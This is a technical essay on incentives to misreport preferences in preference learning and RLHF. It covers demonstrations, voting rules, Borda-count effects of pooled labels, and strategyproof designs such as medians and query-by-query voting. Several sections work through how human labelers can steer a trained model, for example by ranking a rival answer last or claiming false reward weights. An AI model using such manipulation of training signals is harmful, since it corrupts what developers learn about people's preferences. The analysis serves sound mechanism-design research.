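No value of β is enough if someone has several equally good demonstrations. Suppose Ines values paperclips and pins at 0.5 each and staples at 0. If her two colleagues make a pin and a staple, she should make a pin. If they make a paperclip and a staple, she should make a paperclip. She loses nothing by switching between her two favourites, so her best demonstration depends on her colleagues however much she cares about the item she makes. The consequences here are mild, since she always demonstrates one of her favourites and would count as truthful under the July paper's definition.

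Ties do more damage in longer tasks. In the grid simulation, the strategic person got nothing from the third feature. If two routes were equally rewarding, that person could take the one that avoided the third feature, without losing any reward, to offset a partner who wanted it.

### Small exaggerations

Fickinger and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, which guarantees that γ is above zero. A continuous scale such as temperature has no smallest gap, so a person can exaggerate slightly and lose almost nothing.

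Suppose Ines, whose ideal is 22 degrees, first sets the heating for herself while the system watches, and Karl has demonstrated 18. The system then sets their shared office to the average. If Ines demonstrates 22 + e, her own discomfort is e², and her discomfort in the office is (2 − e/2)². She minimises βe² + (2 − e/2)², which gives

e = 4/(4β + 1).

When β is 0, she demonstrates 26, the same as her false request to the original thermostat. She exaggerates less as β increases, demonstrating 22.8 when β is 1 and about 22.1 when β is 10, but the exaggeration never disappears completely.

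A system could try to correct for this exaggeration. Corrections failed earlier because Ines could respond by exaggerating more without any discomfort, but here she has to sit in the warmer room. Suppose β is 1 and she expects Karl's ideal to be 20 on average. If the system multiplies the distance of each demonstration from 20 by about 0.83, her best demonstration is about 22.4, which the system reads as exactly 22, her true ideal. The system learns people's true ideals even though nobody demonstrates theirs.

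So when lying is costly, a designer should not automatically consider only rules that make people honest. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* extends the conditions under which that restriction is harmless to signals that, like demonstrations, do not directly state people's preferences. The thermostat's correction also depends on knowing β. A system that assumed a β of 1 would misread someone who cared either more or less than that about the room they demonstrated in.

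### Three voters and three options

Even when β is too small to rule out lying, it can make profitable lies less common. Fickinger and colleagues measure how common they are by the share of all possible preferences that would give someone a reason to lie in at least one situation. They use the rule from Ines's first example, with three voters, three options and random tie-breaking, and each person's values for the options add up to 1.

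Let a, b and c be a person's values for the three options, from highest to lowest. If the other two people agree, this person's vote cannot improve the outcome. If either of them votes for this person's favourite, an honest vote makes it win. In the only remaining case, the other two split between the second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth (a + b + c)/3 = 1/3, while a vote for the second choice secures b.

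With β at zero, lying therefore pays if b is greater than 1/3. In general it pays if

βb + b > βa + 1/3.

When β is 1, twice the second value must exceed the first value plus 1/3. Values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 fail this test, since 0.8 is less than 0.833, but values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 pass it.

The share of preferences that satisfy the inequality is an area. The possible values of a, b and c form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting the right side of the inequality from the left gives −(β + 1/3) at the first corner, 1/6 at the second and 0 at the third. The boundary between honesty and lying is therefore a straight line from the third corner to the opposite side. It cuts off this share of the triangle:

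(1/6) / (1/6 + β + 1/3) = 1/(6β + 3).

This is 1/3 when β is zero and 1/9 when β is 1, matching the December paper. It falls to 1/63 when β is 10. It never reaches zero, because some people will always like their top two options almost equally.

In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues say that 1/9 of preferences are manipulable when people announce their choice but not when they demonstrate it. By the calculation above, that share is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, and the other 1/9 remains manipulable even when people demonstrate their choice.

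These shares assume that all values are equally likely, and they include anyone who could ever gain from a lie, but actual opportunities are rarer. If the other two voters choose at random, they split between a person's second and third choices in 2/9 of cases, so lying would benefit the person about 7% of the time with β at zero and 2.5% of the time with β at 1. A strategic person also has to recognise the opportunity, and loses some reward by guessing wrong.

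### The grid again, and repeated choices

Fickinger and colleagues also varied β in their grid simulation. Once β passed about 100, the strategic person did best by being honest, and the social welfare from the robot's route rose significantly.

That threshold cannot be compared with M or M/γ, because the program did not calculate how much reward the strategic person would get from the robot's route. As in the feature-matching attack, it instead used the squared distance from a target set of feature counts, so β set the trade-off between reward and squared distance. The simulation supports the direction of the effect in one small environment, but it does not show how much real people would need to care about their demonstrations.

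In the July paper, demonstrations matter because people repeat them. In its bandit apprentice game, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos, people take turns operating a robot by remote control. Each turn, the operator picks one of several options and receives its reward. The robot sees the choice but not the reward. After everyone has had T turns, the robot makes one choice for the group.

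Every time Ines picks a pin instead of a paperclip, she loses at least 0.1. The robot's single choice can be worth at most 0.5 to her, so she should pick a pin no more than five times, however many turns she has. Fickinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot that takes each person's most frequent choice as their vote and picks the option with the most votes. To cast a false vote, a person has to avoid their favourite at least half the time. If nobody's favourite is worth more than C, and every favourite beats the alternatives by more than ε, honesty is the best strategy once the number of turns, T, exceeds 2C/ε, which is ten for Ines.

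The argument also requires that Ines's choices do not affect what her colleagues do on their turns. In the July model, everyone benefits from whatever the robot makes on any turn, and people can respond to one another's past choices. Suppose Karl values paperclips, pins and staples at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the reverse of Ines. If both choose their favourites, each gets 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 from every pair of turns. If both make pins, each gets 0.8. If Karl is willing to make pins for as long as Ines does, she gains by making pins, and extra turns increase that gain instead of discouraging her from making them.

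In this case, dishonesty would help the robot, because pins have the highest total value. Ines and Karl would show it a compromise that neither would have chosen alone.

### Why honest favourites are not enough

A robot that sees only honest demonstrations may still choose badly. The December paper gives an example with two people and three options, which we can apply to the office:

| | Paperclips | Pins | Staples |
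|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Karl | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Pins are the best choice for the group, but when both demonstrate honestly, Ines makes paperclips and Karl makes staples. The robot never sees anyone make a pin. Watching for longer doesn't help, since both would go on making their favourites.

Fickinger and colleagues proved a general version of this in July. With one person who always picks the best option, the robot can learn what to do without losing any welfare, but with several people, some preferences make the robot's loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the example, choosing paperclips or staples instead of pins loses 0.2 each time.

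This result does not depend on incentives. A larger β would stop Ines from exaggerating, but it would also keep her from ever demonstrating her second choice. The robot therefore needs some way to learn which options people would accept, as well as which they like most.

### Getting people to reveal a full ranking

Fickinger and colleagues' solution is to let people work down their lists. From here on, M stands for the number of options. The algorithm in the December paper runs for up to M rounds:

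1. In each round, every person picks an option. The robot carries it out only if that person has not picked it before.
2. A newly picked option earns 1 point in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on.
3. After each round, the robot stops with probability 1 − 1/2^(1/M) and chooses an option completely at random.
4. If it gets through all M rounds, it chooses by lottery, giving each option a chance proportional to its points.

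With three options, the chance of stopping after each round is about 21%. The robot has a 50% chance of reaching the final lottery, whatever M is.

People have reason to pick their favourites first because they prefer rewards sooner and the robot might stop before later rounds. The order of their picks then reveals their ranking. The points give them the same incentive. Everyone who works through the list hands out the same set of points, and each point adds the same chance of winning, so it makes sense to give the most points to their favourite option.

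The final choice is a known voting rule, which Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) call the harmonic rule in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*. They note that it is strategyproof when people submit rankings. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because the lottery amounts to picking one person at random and then picking at random from the top of that person's list. Honest rankings would be best under this rule even with β at zero, though living with the results of a demonstration adds another reason to be honest.

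The algorithm as written has a loophole that the voting rule lacks. Someone who repeats an earlier pick gets nothing that round, but also gives no points to their remaining options. Suppose Ines and Karl have the values in the table above and the robot reaches the final lottery. If both rank everything honestly, paperclips and staples have 4/3 points each and pins have 1, so the lottery is worth about 0.33 to Ines. If she picks paperclips again in the last round, staples lose 1/3 of a point and the lottery is worth 0.36. She gives up nothing, because a staple is worth nothing to her. The robot could close this loophole by refusing repeated picks.

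### How much welfare the ranking secures

Fickinger and colleagues measure the result by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable social welfare and the welfare the robot delivers. They show that distortion grows no faster than √(M log M). Their proof uses the July paper's assumption that each person's rewards add up to 1, and the reason the algorithm mixes two lotteries is clear from the proof.

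Let n be the number of people and W the total value of the best option. If someone ranks that option third, it can be worth at most 1/3 to them, because they value at least two others at least as highly and the three values cannot add up to more than 1. The same reasoning applies at every rank, so the best option receives at least W points. Everyone together gives out nH points, where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M.

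The points lottery therefore picks the best option with probability at least W/(nH). Since the robot uses this lottery half the time, the distortion is at most 2nH/W. This bound is good when W is large. When W is small, the completely random choice gives a better bound, because it delivers n/M on average and so limits the distortion to 2MW/n. The two bounds are equal when W is n√(H/M), where both are 2√(MH). Since H grows like the logarithm of M, this gives the stated order.

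With 100 options, the robot is guaranteed to deliver at least about 1/46 of the best possible welfare, compared with 1/100 for a completely random choice. Ebadian and colleagues report that, with M options, no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than a fraction on the order of 1/√(M log M). Rules that need not be strategyproof can reach the order of 1/√M, so requiring strategyproofness weakens the worst-case guarantee only by a factor that grows slowly with M.

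These formulas describe growth for large M, but a robot often has only a few options. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) calculate exact worst cases for up to five options, where lower numbers are better. Their figures for what they call the Golden Rule match the algorithm's mixture of lotteries.

| Options | Algorithm's mixture | Points lottery alone | Random dictatorship | Best lottery based on points |
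|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.276 | 1.987 | 2.155 | 1.870 |
| 4 | 2.751 | 2.354 | 3.000 | 2.188 |
| 5 | 3.173 | 2.682 | 4.000 | 2.474 |

With three options, the algorithm has a worse guarantee than picking one person and following their first choice. Its guarantee is better with four or more, but dropping the random half would improve it at all three sizes.

It also does little for Ines and Karl. Counting both halves, the algorithm chooses pins about 30% of the time, slightly less often than a robot that ignored everything it saw. Its expected total is about 0.66, compared with 0.8 if it always chose pins. Pins often lose because two second places earn fewer points than a first and a third. A ranking also cannot show how good a compromise is. If Ines and Karl each valued pins at 0.1 and their favourites at 0.9, they would submit the same rankings, but pins would be the worst choice for the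 group.

### When the robot does most of the work

Collegial mechanisms work by making the demonstration matter more than what the robot does afterward, but people usually want a robot because it will do much more than they can. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledged in July that the demonstration matters less the more often the robot acts.

In the first example, Ines stopped lying once β reached 2/3. If she makes one item and the robot then makes 1,000, β is 1/1,000. To raise it to 2/3, she would have to make at least 667 items herself while the robot watched. In the three-voter model, a β of 1/1,000 leaves almost exactly a third of preferences manipulable, about the same share as if demonstrations had no effect on the voters' own payoffs. A more capable robot makes the problem worse even if it acts only once, because a person who stands to gain more from its behaviour can accept a larger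 loss from a false demonstration and still come out ahead.

The people could work alongside the robot for longer, as in the bandit game. But while they operate it, the robot does what each operator wants instead of what is best for the group. Honest turns by Ines and Karl each produce a total of 0.6, when pins would produce 0.8. Using more demonstrations to get honesty delays the benefit that the demonstrations were meant to make possible.

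People may also differ in how much they lose by giving a false demonstration. Suppose Ines has to live in the room where she demonstrates her preferred temperature, while Karl demonstrates his in a room he never uses. She shows something close to 22 degrees and he shows 14, so the average is about 18, which is what he wants. People with the most to lose from a false demonstration are less likely to give one, which gives everyone else an advantage.

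The loss to the person giving a false demonstration also has to come from the preference the system is trying to learn. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the chatbot Tay would have avoided its problems by reading people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. Those consequences would make people more polite, but the system would learn what people are willing to write in front of an employer, which may differ from what they want.

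The approach is most promising where a system learns from things people already do for themselves and then makes modest changes, such as a thermostat that learns from how people heat their own homes. It is much less promising in RLHF. A labeler who marks one of two answers as better usually has no use for either answer, so β is close to zero.

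## How labelers can steer a model trained on their comparisons

In each comparison, a labeler can report only that one answer is better than another. To steer the model, they have to exploit the way developers combine these labels.

### One score for everyone

Developers usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If someone values answer a at u(a) and answer b at u(b), the model gives the probability that they mark a as better as

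exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

This is the assumption behind maximum entropy IRL, applied to a choice between two options. The chance that a person picks each answer depends only on the gap between the two answers' values. If there is no gap, the person is equally likely to pick either one. With a gap of 1, they pick the better answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95% of the time.

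Developers then choose the scores that make the collected labels most probable. If all the labels came from one person who fits the formula, the scores would match that person's values, up to a constant. But developers usually pool many people's labels and fit a single score to each answer, and the reward model has no input for who gave which label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information hidden context. It proves that the pooled scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. For labels, the equivalent is the share of comparisons that an answer wins, averaged over its rivals.

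The reason is similar to the one for feature matching. Let p(a, b) be the share of labels that favour a over b, and s(a) the score of a. At the best-fitting scores, the following holds for every answer a:

sum over b of p(a, b) = sum over b of exp(s(a)) / (exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))).

The left side is how often answer a wins, and the right side is how often the scores predict it will win. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the answers with the most wins must have the highest scores. The fit has to match only each answer's total, so it can be wrong about individual pairs.

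Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited labels, reward models that can assign any scores, and labelers who compare every pair equally often. The last assumption matters because whoever selects the pairs can change the result without anyone mislabeling anything. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on labels without a separate reward model, also follows a version of the Borda count, weighted by how often each answer appears. In one of its examples, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the model's ranking of two others.

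### Ranking a rival last

Suppose Ines, Mara and Karl train an office chatbot by comparing four answers to a visitor's question: a short one, a detailed one, a jokey one and a rambling one. Each labels all six pairs and always marks the answer they prefer. Ines and Mara like the short answer best, followed by the detailed, jokey and rambling ones. Karl has the same ranking except that he puts the detailed answer ahead of the short one. The table shows how many of its nine comparisons each answer wins.

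| Ranking that Karl's labels follow | Short | Detailed | Jokey | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, short, jokey, rambling (honest) | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Detailed, jokey, rambling, short | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Karl makes the detailed answer win by moving the short one to the bottom of his ranking. This changes only his two labels comparing the short answer with the jokey and rambling ones. His label comparing the short answer with the detailed one stays the same and is honest, so a developer who checked only that comparison would find nothing wrong. Two of the three labelers still mark the short answer as better than the detailed one.

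Ines and Mara could respond by ranking the detailed answer last. The short and jokey answers would then tie with six wins each, although all three labelers really rank the jokey answer third.

Siththaranjan and colleagues cite the incentive to misreport as a known property of the Borda count but do not test it on labelers. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that labelers can sometimes gain by misreporting. Under the Borda count, they can do this by ranking the strongest rival to their preferred answer below answers that have no chance of winning. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) applies this strategy to public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. Supporters of one model can lift it above a close rival by voting on comparisons with unrelated models. They must first work out which anonymous model wrote each answer, which labelers who judge the answers themselves do not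 need to do.

Labelers may have sympathetic reasons to misreport their preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money. A low-income student's label counts no more than anyone else's, however much the information matters to them. The student could give the grants more weight by marking the most popular alternatives as worse than answers that nobody wants.

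Developers cannot fix this by using a better algorithm on the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to people, even with unlimited data.

### Pretending to care

Some newer methods track who gave each label and estimate each person's reward function separately. Kleine Buening and colleagues examine two of them. Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses the answer with the highest total reward, after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, while MaxMin-RLHF chooses the answer that is best for the worst-off labeler. Both rely on estimates of how strongly people feel, which are possible because labels are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, someone who marks an answer as better 95% of the time has a stronger preference than someone who does so 73% of the time. A labeler can therefore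 misreport the strength of a preference, as well as its direction, by changing how consistently they label.

The proofs treat a reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features and assume enough data to estimate everyone's weights perfectly. In an office version of their first example, Ines cares only about brevity and Karl only about friendliness, each with a weight of 1. One answer scores 1/2 on both features. The other scores 3/4 for brevity and 0 for friendliness.

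If both label honestly, the balanced answer has the higher total, 1 against 3/4 for the brief answer, and Ines gets 1/2. She could instead label as if she disliked friendliness as much as she likes brevity. The balanced answer would then appear worth nothing to her, its total would drop to 1/2, and the brief answer would win, giving her 3/4. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if Karl gives half his weight to each feature. With honest labels, the balanced answer is best for the worst-off person, at 1/2 each. After the lie, Ines appears to get nothing from it, so the method switches to the brief answer.

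Kleine Buening and colleagues then show that one strategic labeler can ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose ten labelers care only about accuracy, and an eleventh, Karl, cares only about whether an answer mentions his football club, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares whether the answer rhymes. The method accepts weights of up to 10.

| | Accuracy | Football club | Rhyme | True total | Total if Karl claims to love rhyme |
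|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 9.999 | 9.999 |
| Answer b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 9.9995 |

Karl labels as if he gave rhyme a weight of 10 and cared about nothing else. Answer b now appears very slightly better than answer a, so the method chooses it. He gains 0.01, and the other ten lose everything they had. Exaggerating his real preference would not have been enough, because answer b barely mentions the club, and even a weight of 10 would have added only 0.1 to its total. Rhyme is useful to Karl because answer b has a lot of it and no one else's labels count against rhyme.

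Kleine Buening and colleagues bring the true total as close to zero as they like by shrinking the football club's share. But the construction depends heavily on the scale of the weights. Each of the ten honest labelers uses a tenth of the weight the method allows, while Karl claims all of it, so he counts for as much as the other ten combined. If the method rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, his claim could add at most 1 to answer b, against 10 for answer a.

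Rescaling would not stop Ines, though. It would shrink her false weights of 1 and −1 to about 0.71 and −0.71, but the brief answer would still win, 0.53 to 0.50. A common scale therefore limits the damage one labeler can do, but it does not make the method strategyproof.

### Submitting a whole reward model

Labelers' comparisons give only partial information about their reward functions, but an organisation could submit a complete one. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group submits its size and a reward model, which assigns a value to every possible answer. The values cannot be negative, and either their maximum or their sum must be the same for every group. The company then looks for the language model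 that maximises total reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Suppose two groups of equal size are judging three answers, which the original model gives equally often. The first group values them at 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the second at 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Every answer has a total of 1.2, so honest reports leave the model unchanged and each group's expected value is 0.6. If the first group reports 0 instead of 0.2 for its least favourite answer, that answer becomes less likely and the other two more likely. With a commonly used penalty at strength 1, the first group's expected value rises to about 0.63 and the second's falls to about 0.57.

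A group can benefit from this lie without knowing what the other group wants. Taking probability away from the answer a group likes least can only help that group, and Sun and colleagues prove that some such misreport beats honesty whatever the others report. They assume that the group places some value on every answer and does not value them all equally. Karl's lie is riskier because he has to know which answer is the main rival to his favourite.

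A group that already values its least favourite answer at 0 cannot lower that value further. Sun and colleagues show that honesty is still suboptimal for many common penalties under a condition that they argue usually holds.

They also tested exaggeration on versions of Meta's Llama-2 7B language model. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In another, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted summaries of high overall quality. A group could overstate its size, or exaggerate its own reward model and subtract some of the other group's. Doubling its own and subtracting the other's once gives the formula that Fickinger and colleagues derived for two people who give demonstrations. Both strategies gave the group a model it valued more.

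The tests show that the incentive to misreport persists in real language models, but they simplify the training. Sun and colleagues trained one model for each goal, blended the models in different proportions, and let the company choose among the blends. The groups were reward models with known scores, so nobody had to guess what the other side wanted. Charging groups for their influence removed the gain from misreporting.

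### When pooled labels make honesty the best strategy

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved that ordinary pooled RLHF can be strategyproof. In their model, a trained system repeatedly chooses between two options, and people's rewards are weighted sums of the options' features. Three further conditions have to hold:

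- Labels are noiseless, so an honest labeler always marks the preferred option.
- The system faces the same choices in use, in the same proportions, as labelers faced in training.
- The system does not always pick the option with the higher score. It picks each one with the probability that the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula gives for the fitted scores.

The proof relies on fitted scores matching total wins. Because rewards are sums over features, matching these totals is enough to determine how well everyone can expect to do under the system. On average, people do as well as they would if the system drew a labeler at random for every choice and copied that person's label. Under that procedure, a false label would matter only when the system drew the person who gave it, and that person would then get the option they like less.

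This does not contradict Gibbard's theorem, because each person's total reward is the sum of their rewards from the separate choices, as it was when Ines and Karl each picked one of the robot's two items.

Karl's lie shows the effect of each condition. Suppose he values the detailed answer at 1, the short one at 0.4, the jokey one at 0.2 and the rambling one at 0. The labels are the same as before, and only the chatbot's task changes. "By probability" means each answer's chance is proportional to the exponential of its score.

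| Answers the chatbot chooses from | How it chooses | Karl's value if honest | If he ranks the short answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the four, drawn at random | By probability | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Two of the four, drawn at random | Always the higher score | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| The short and detailed answers only | By probability | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| All four | By probability | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| All four | Always the highest score | 0.40 | 1.00 |

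Only the first row meets all the conditions, and it is the only one in which lying makes Karl worse off. His false labels make the chatbot more likely to choose the detailed answer over the short one, but also more likely to choose jokey and rambling answers over the short one, and those choices affect him too.

In the second row, the chatbot always gives the higher-scoring answer, so once the detailed answer's score passes the short one's, the chatbot always chooses the detailed answer over the short one. The short answer still scores higher than the jokey and rambling ones, so Karl's lie about them does him no harm.

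In the third row, labelers compared all four answers, but the chatbot in use chooses only between the short and detailed ones. Karl's lie raises the chance of the detailed answer from 33% to 61%. He used the jokey and rambling answers to lower the short answer's score, and he never has to read them.

In the fourth row, the chatbot chooses among all four answers at once. Karl's lie helps the detailed answer more than it helps the jokey and rambling ones, which is enough to make lying worthwhile for him. Lying would not be worthwhile if he liked the short answer nearly as much as the detailed one. The last row is the Borda count again.

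Language models in practice are more like the lower rows. They can write an enormous number of answers, users ask them questions that no labeler has seen, and developers train them to score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that without a penalty for departing from the original model, training puts all the probability on the Borda winner. A weak penalty has nearly the same effect. Suppose 60% of labels favour one of two answers, and the original model gave both equally often. The trained model gives the favoured answer 60% of the time with a penalty of strength 1, but 98% of the time with a penalty of strength 0.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result is therefore more useful as a guide to designing systems than as reassurance about existing ones.

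### What noisy labels give away

When labels are noisy, a labeler can gain by lying even if the other conditions hold. Karl's preference for the detailed answer over the short one has a strength of 0.6, so under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model he would mark the detailed answer as better only 65% of the time. If he marks it every time, he moves the chatbot toward the answer he prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler in this position always gains by labeling as if they felt more strongly, and that a larger exaggeration is always better.

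Whether Karl is being dishonest depends on where the noise comes from. If he marks the short answer 35% of the time because he misreads or hurries, marking the detailed one every time is just careful work. If the 35% reflects how weak his preference is, he is overstating it. Kleine Buening and colleagues' model doesn't allow labelers to flip individual labels, but a labeler can overstate a preference to much the same effect by adopting a false reward function with larger weights.

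The gain is small for decisive people. A labeler who marks their preferred option on a question 99% of the time can raise that option's share of their own votes by at most one percentage point. Wojtowicz and colleagues show more generally that the difference from the noiseless case shrinks exponentially as people's weakest preferences get stronger.

Noise also explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that recover the strength of people's preferences from noisy labels and then pick the single best policy, so a labeler can gain by claiming to care more or to care about something else. With noiseless labels, each comparison is just a vote for one side or the other, so labelers can't exaggerate how much they care. That protects the system from Karl, but it doesn't help the students who need Pell Grants, since their votes would count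 as much as those of people who would slightly prefer to read about something else.

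## Rules that make honesty pay, and what they cost

Designers who want honest reports can use a rule whose outcome doesn't change when people exaggerate, or they can charge people for their influence. Both approaches have drawbacks, and how serious they are depends largely on what the designer can assume about people's preferences.

### Medians

Suppose Mara, Ines and Karl share an office lamp with a dial from 0 to 10. Mara wants it at 2, Ines at 5 and Karl at 9, and the system sets it to the median request, which is 5. Karl would like more light, but any request above 5 leaves the median where it is, and a request below 5 lowers it. Mara has the same problem in the other direction, and Ines already has what she wants, so nobody can pull the median closer to their own ideal by misreporting.

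This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has one favourite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose Karl likes 9 best but would rather work in near darkness at 2 than at 5. He could then lower the median to 2 by asking for 2.

The median also doesn't depend on how far the other people's ideals are from it. If discomfort is the square of the distance from a person's ideal, this makes little difference here, since total discomfort is 25 at the median and 24.7 at the average. But if Ines also wanted 2, the median would be 2 and total discomfort would be 49, compared with 33 at the average.

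### Several features at once

A chatbot's answers differ in many ways, so they can't be compared on a single scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of people's weights for each feature separately, then look for the best policy under those medians. This method is not strategyproof without a further condition.

Take the two answers from the earlier example. The balanced one scores 1/2 for both brevity and friendliness, and the brief one scores 3/4 for brevity and 0 for friendliness. Three labelers have these weights:

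| | Brevity | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 0.4 |
| Karl | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mara | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Under the median weights, the balanced answer wins by 0.45 to 0.375. Ines slightly prefers the brief answer, which is worth 0.75 to her against 0.70 for the balanced one. If she labels as if she didn't care about friendliness, the median weight on friendliness falls to 0 and the brief answer wins by 0.375 to 0.25. She doesn't dislike friendliness, but in this choice she has to give some up to get more brevity.

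Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out such trade-offs with a hyperrectangle assumption. The average feature scores that the system can achieve must fill a box, so that it can raise or lower any feature's score without affecting the others. The best policy then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Only the signs of the medians matter, so the labelers in effect vote by majority on whether they want more or less of each feature. If Ines likes a feature and the median is still negative, claiming to like it more doesn't change the policy.

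The assumption is strong. A chatbot can be brief and friendly, but people often disagree about qualities it can't combine, such as brevity and thoroughness.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

The system has to estimate people's weights from noisy labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is named after maximum likelihood estimates, the weights that make a person's labels most probable. It has five steps:

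1. Find the maximum likelihood estimate for each labeler.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the labeler was using.
3. Pick one candidate from every labeler's region and take the median for each feature. The set of all medians obtainable this way shows how uncertain the group's median is.
4. Rate each policy by its lowest value under any of these medians.
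5. Choose the policy with the highest rating.

If the system knew exactly which weights each labeler was using, honesty would be the best strategy for everyone. With a limited number of labels, an estimation error can flip the sign of a median, and a lie may then help. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a labeler can gain is, with high probability, on the order of

κ √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each person labels. The factor κ is large if those comparisons reveal little about some policy the system might choose. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually require good data only about the best policy. Here a lie could steer the system to almost any policy, so the data has to cover them all. Labelers can't influence κ, because it depends on which pairs they see and not on how they label them.

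The second bound concerns social welfare. With k labelers, the average loss per person is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + k κ* √(d/n),

where κ* measures how well the data covers the best policy. The √(d/k) part comes from using a median instead of an average, and the rest comes from estimating weights. The factor k makes large groups expensive. If the number of labelers doubles, each of them has to label four times as many comparisons to keep the estimation part the same, so the total number of labels rises eightfold.

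The √(d/k) part also relies on a lemma that the median of many people's weights approaches the mean. This holds if the weights are spread symmetrically but can fail if they are skewed, a condition that Kleine Buening and colleagues do not state. Suppose two thirds of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and the other third give it 4. The mean is 2/3, so the group would benefit from more of the feature, but the algorithm provides as little of it as possible because the median is −1. Adding labelers in the same proportions doesn't help.

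### The price without extra assumptions

Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that without the box assumption, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare in the worst case, or 1% with 100 labelers.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each option has its own feature, and each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost 0. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a method doesn't use chance and no labeler can gain by lying, it must be a dictatorship or have at most two possible outcomes. Suppose the dictator's second choice is everyone else's first choice, and everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last. The dictator's favourite then has a total value of about 1, while the other option has a total of about k, the number of labelers. A rule with two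 fixed outcomes can do even worse, since everyone may rank both low.

For methods that use chance, the proof uses an example where every labeler has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. The shared option has a total value of about k, and every other option about 1 or less. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules that choose between two fixed options. In this example, a dictatorship always picks one labeler's favourite, so it never picks the shared option, and the two-option rules seldom pick it when there are many options.

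But Gibbard's theorem allows any unilateral rule, and not all of these are dictatorships. A system could draw a labeler at random and then toss a coin between that person's top two choices. Labelers would have no reason to lie, because an honest ranking puts their two favorite options on top. With ten labelers, this lottery picks the shared option at least half the time, for an expected total of about 5.5 out of 10, whereas the proof allows only about 1.

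A different example seems to repair the argument. Each labeler has 99 favourites that nobody else likes, all worth almost 1, and ranks the shared option hundredth, also worth almost 1. A strategyproof lottery that treats all options alike can't give someone's hundredth choice a better chance than their first 99, so it picks the shared option at most about 1% of the time. Favouring particular options doesn't improve the worst case, because the shared option might not be among them. Longer lists bring the result as close to 1/k as we like. The bound therefore probably holds for methods that use chance, although the published proof doesn't establish this.

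### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the bound because the system in their model makes many separate choices between two options, which they call queries. For each query, the system uses each person's reported weights to work out which option that person would pick, and counts this as their vote. It can combine the votes by any rule under which an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely to win and a unanimous vote always wins. Two such rules are simple majority and random dictatorship, which gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

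All such rules are strategyproof, for the same reason as when Ines and Karl each picked one of the robot's two items. Rewards add up across queries, and in each query a vote for the preferred option can only help. Honest weights produce that vote in every query. Claiming larger weights has no effect, because only the direction of a vote counts. These rules don't need the box assumption, because a vote on one query doesn't limit what the system can do in the next.

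Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected reward as random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to draw a person at random for each answer. To build this model, the developer has to know how often the system will face each query.

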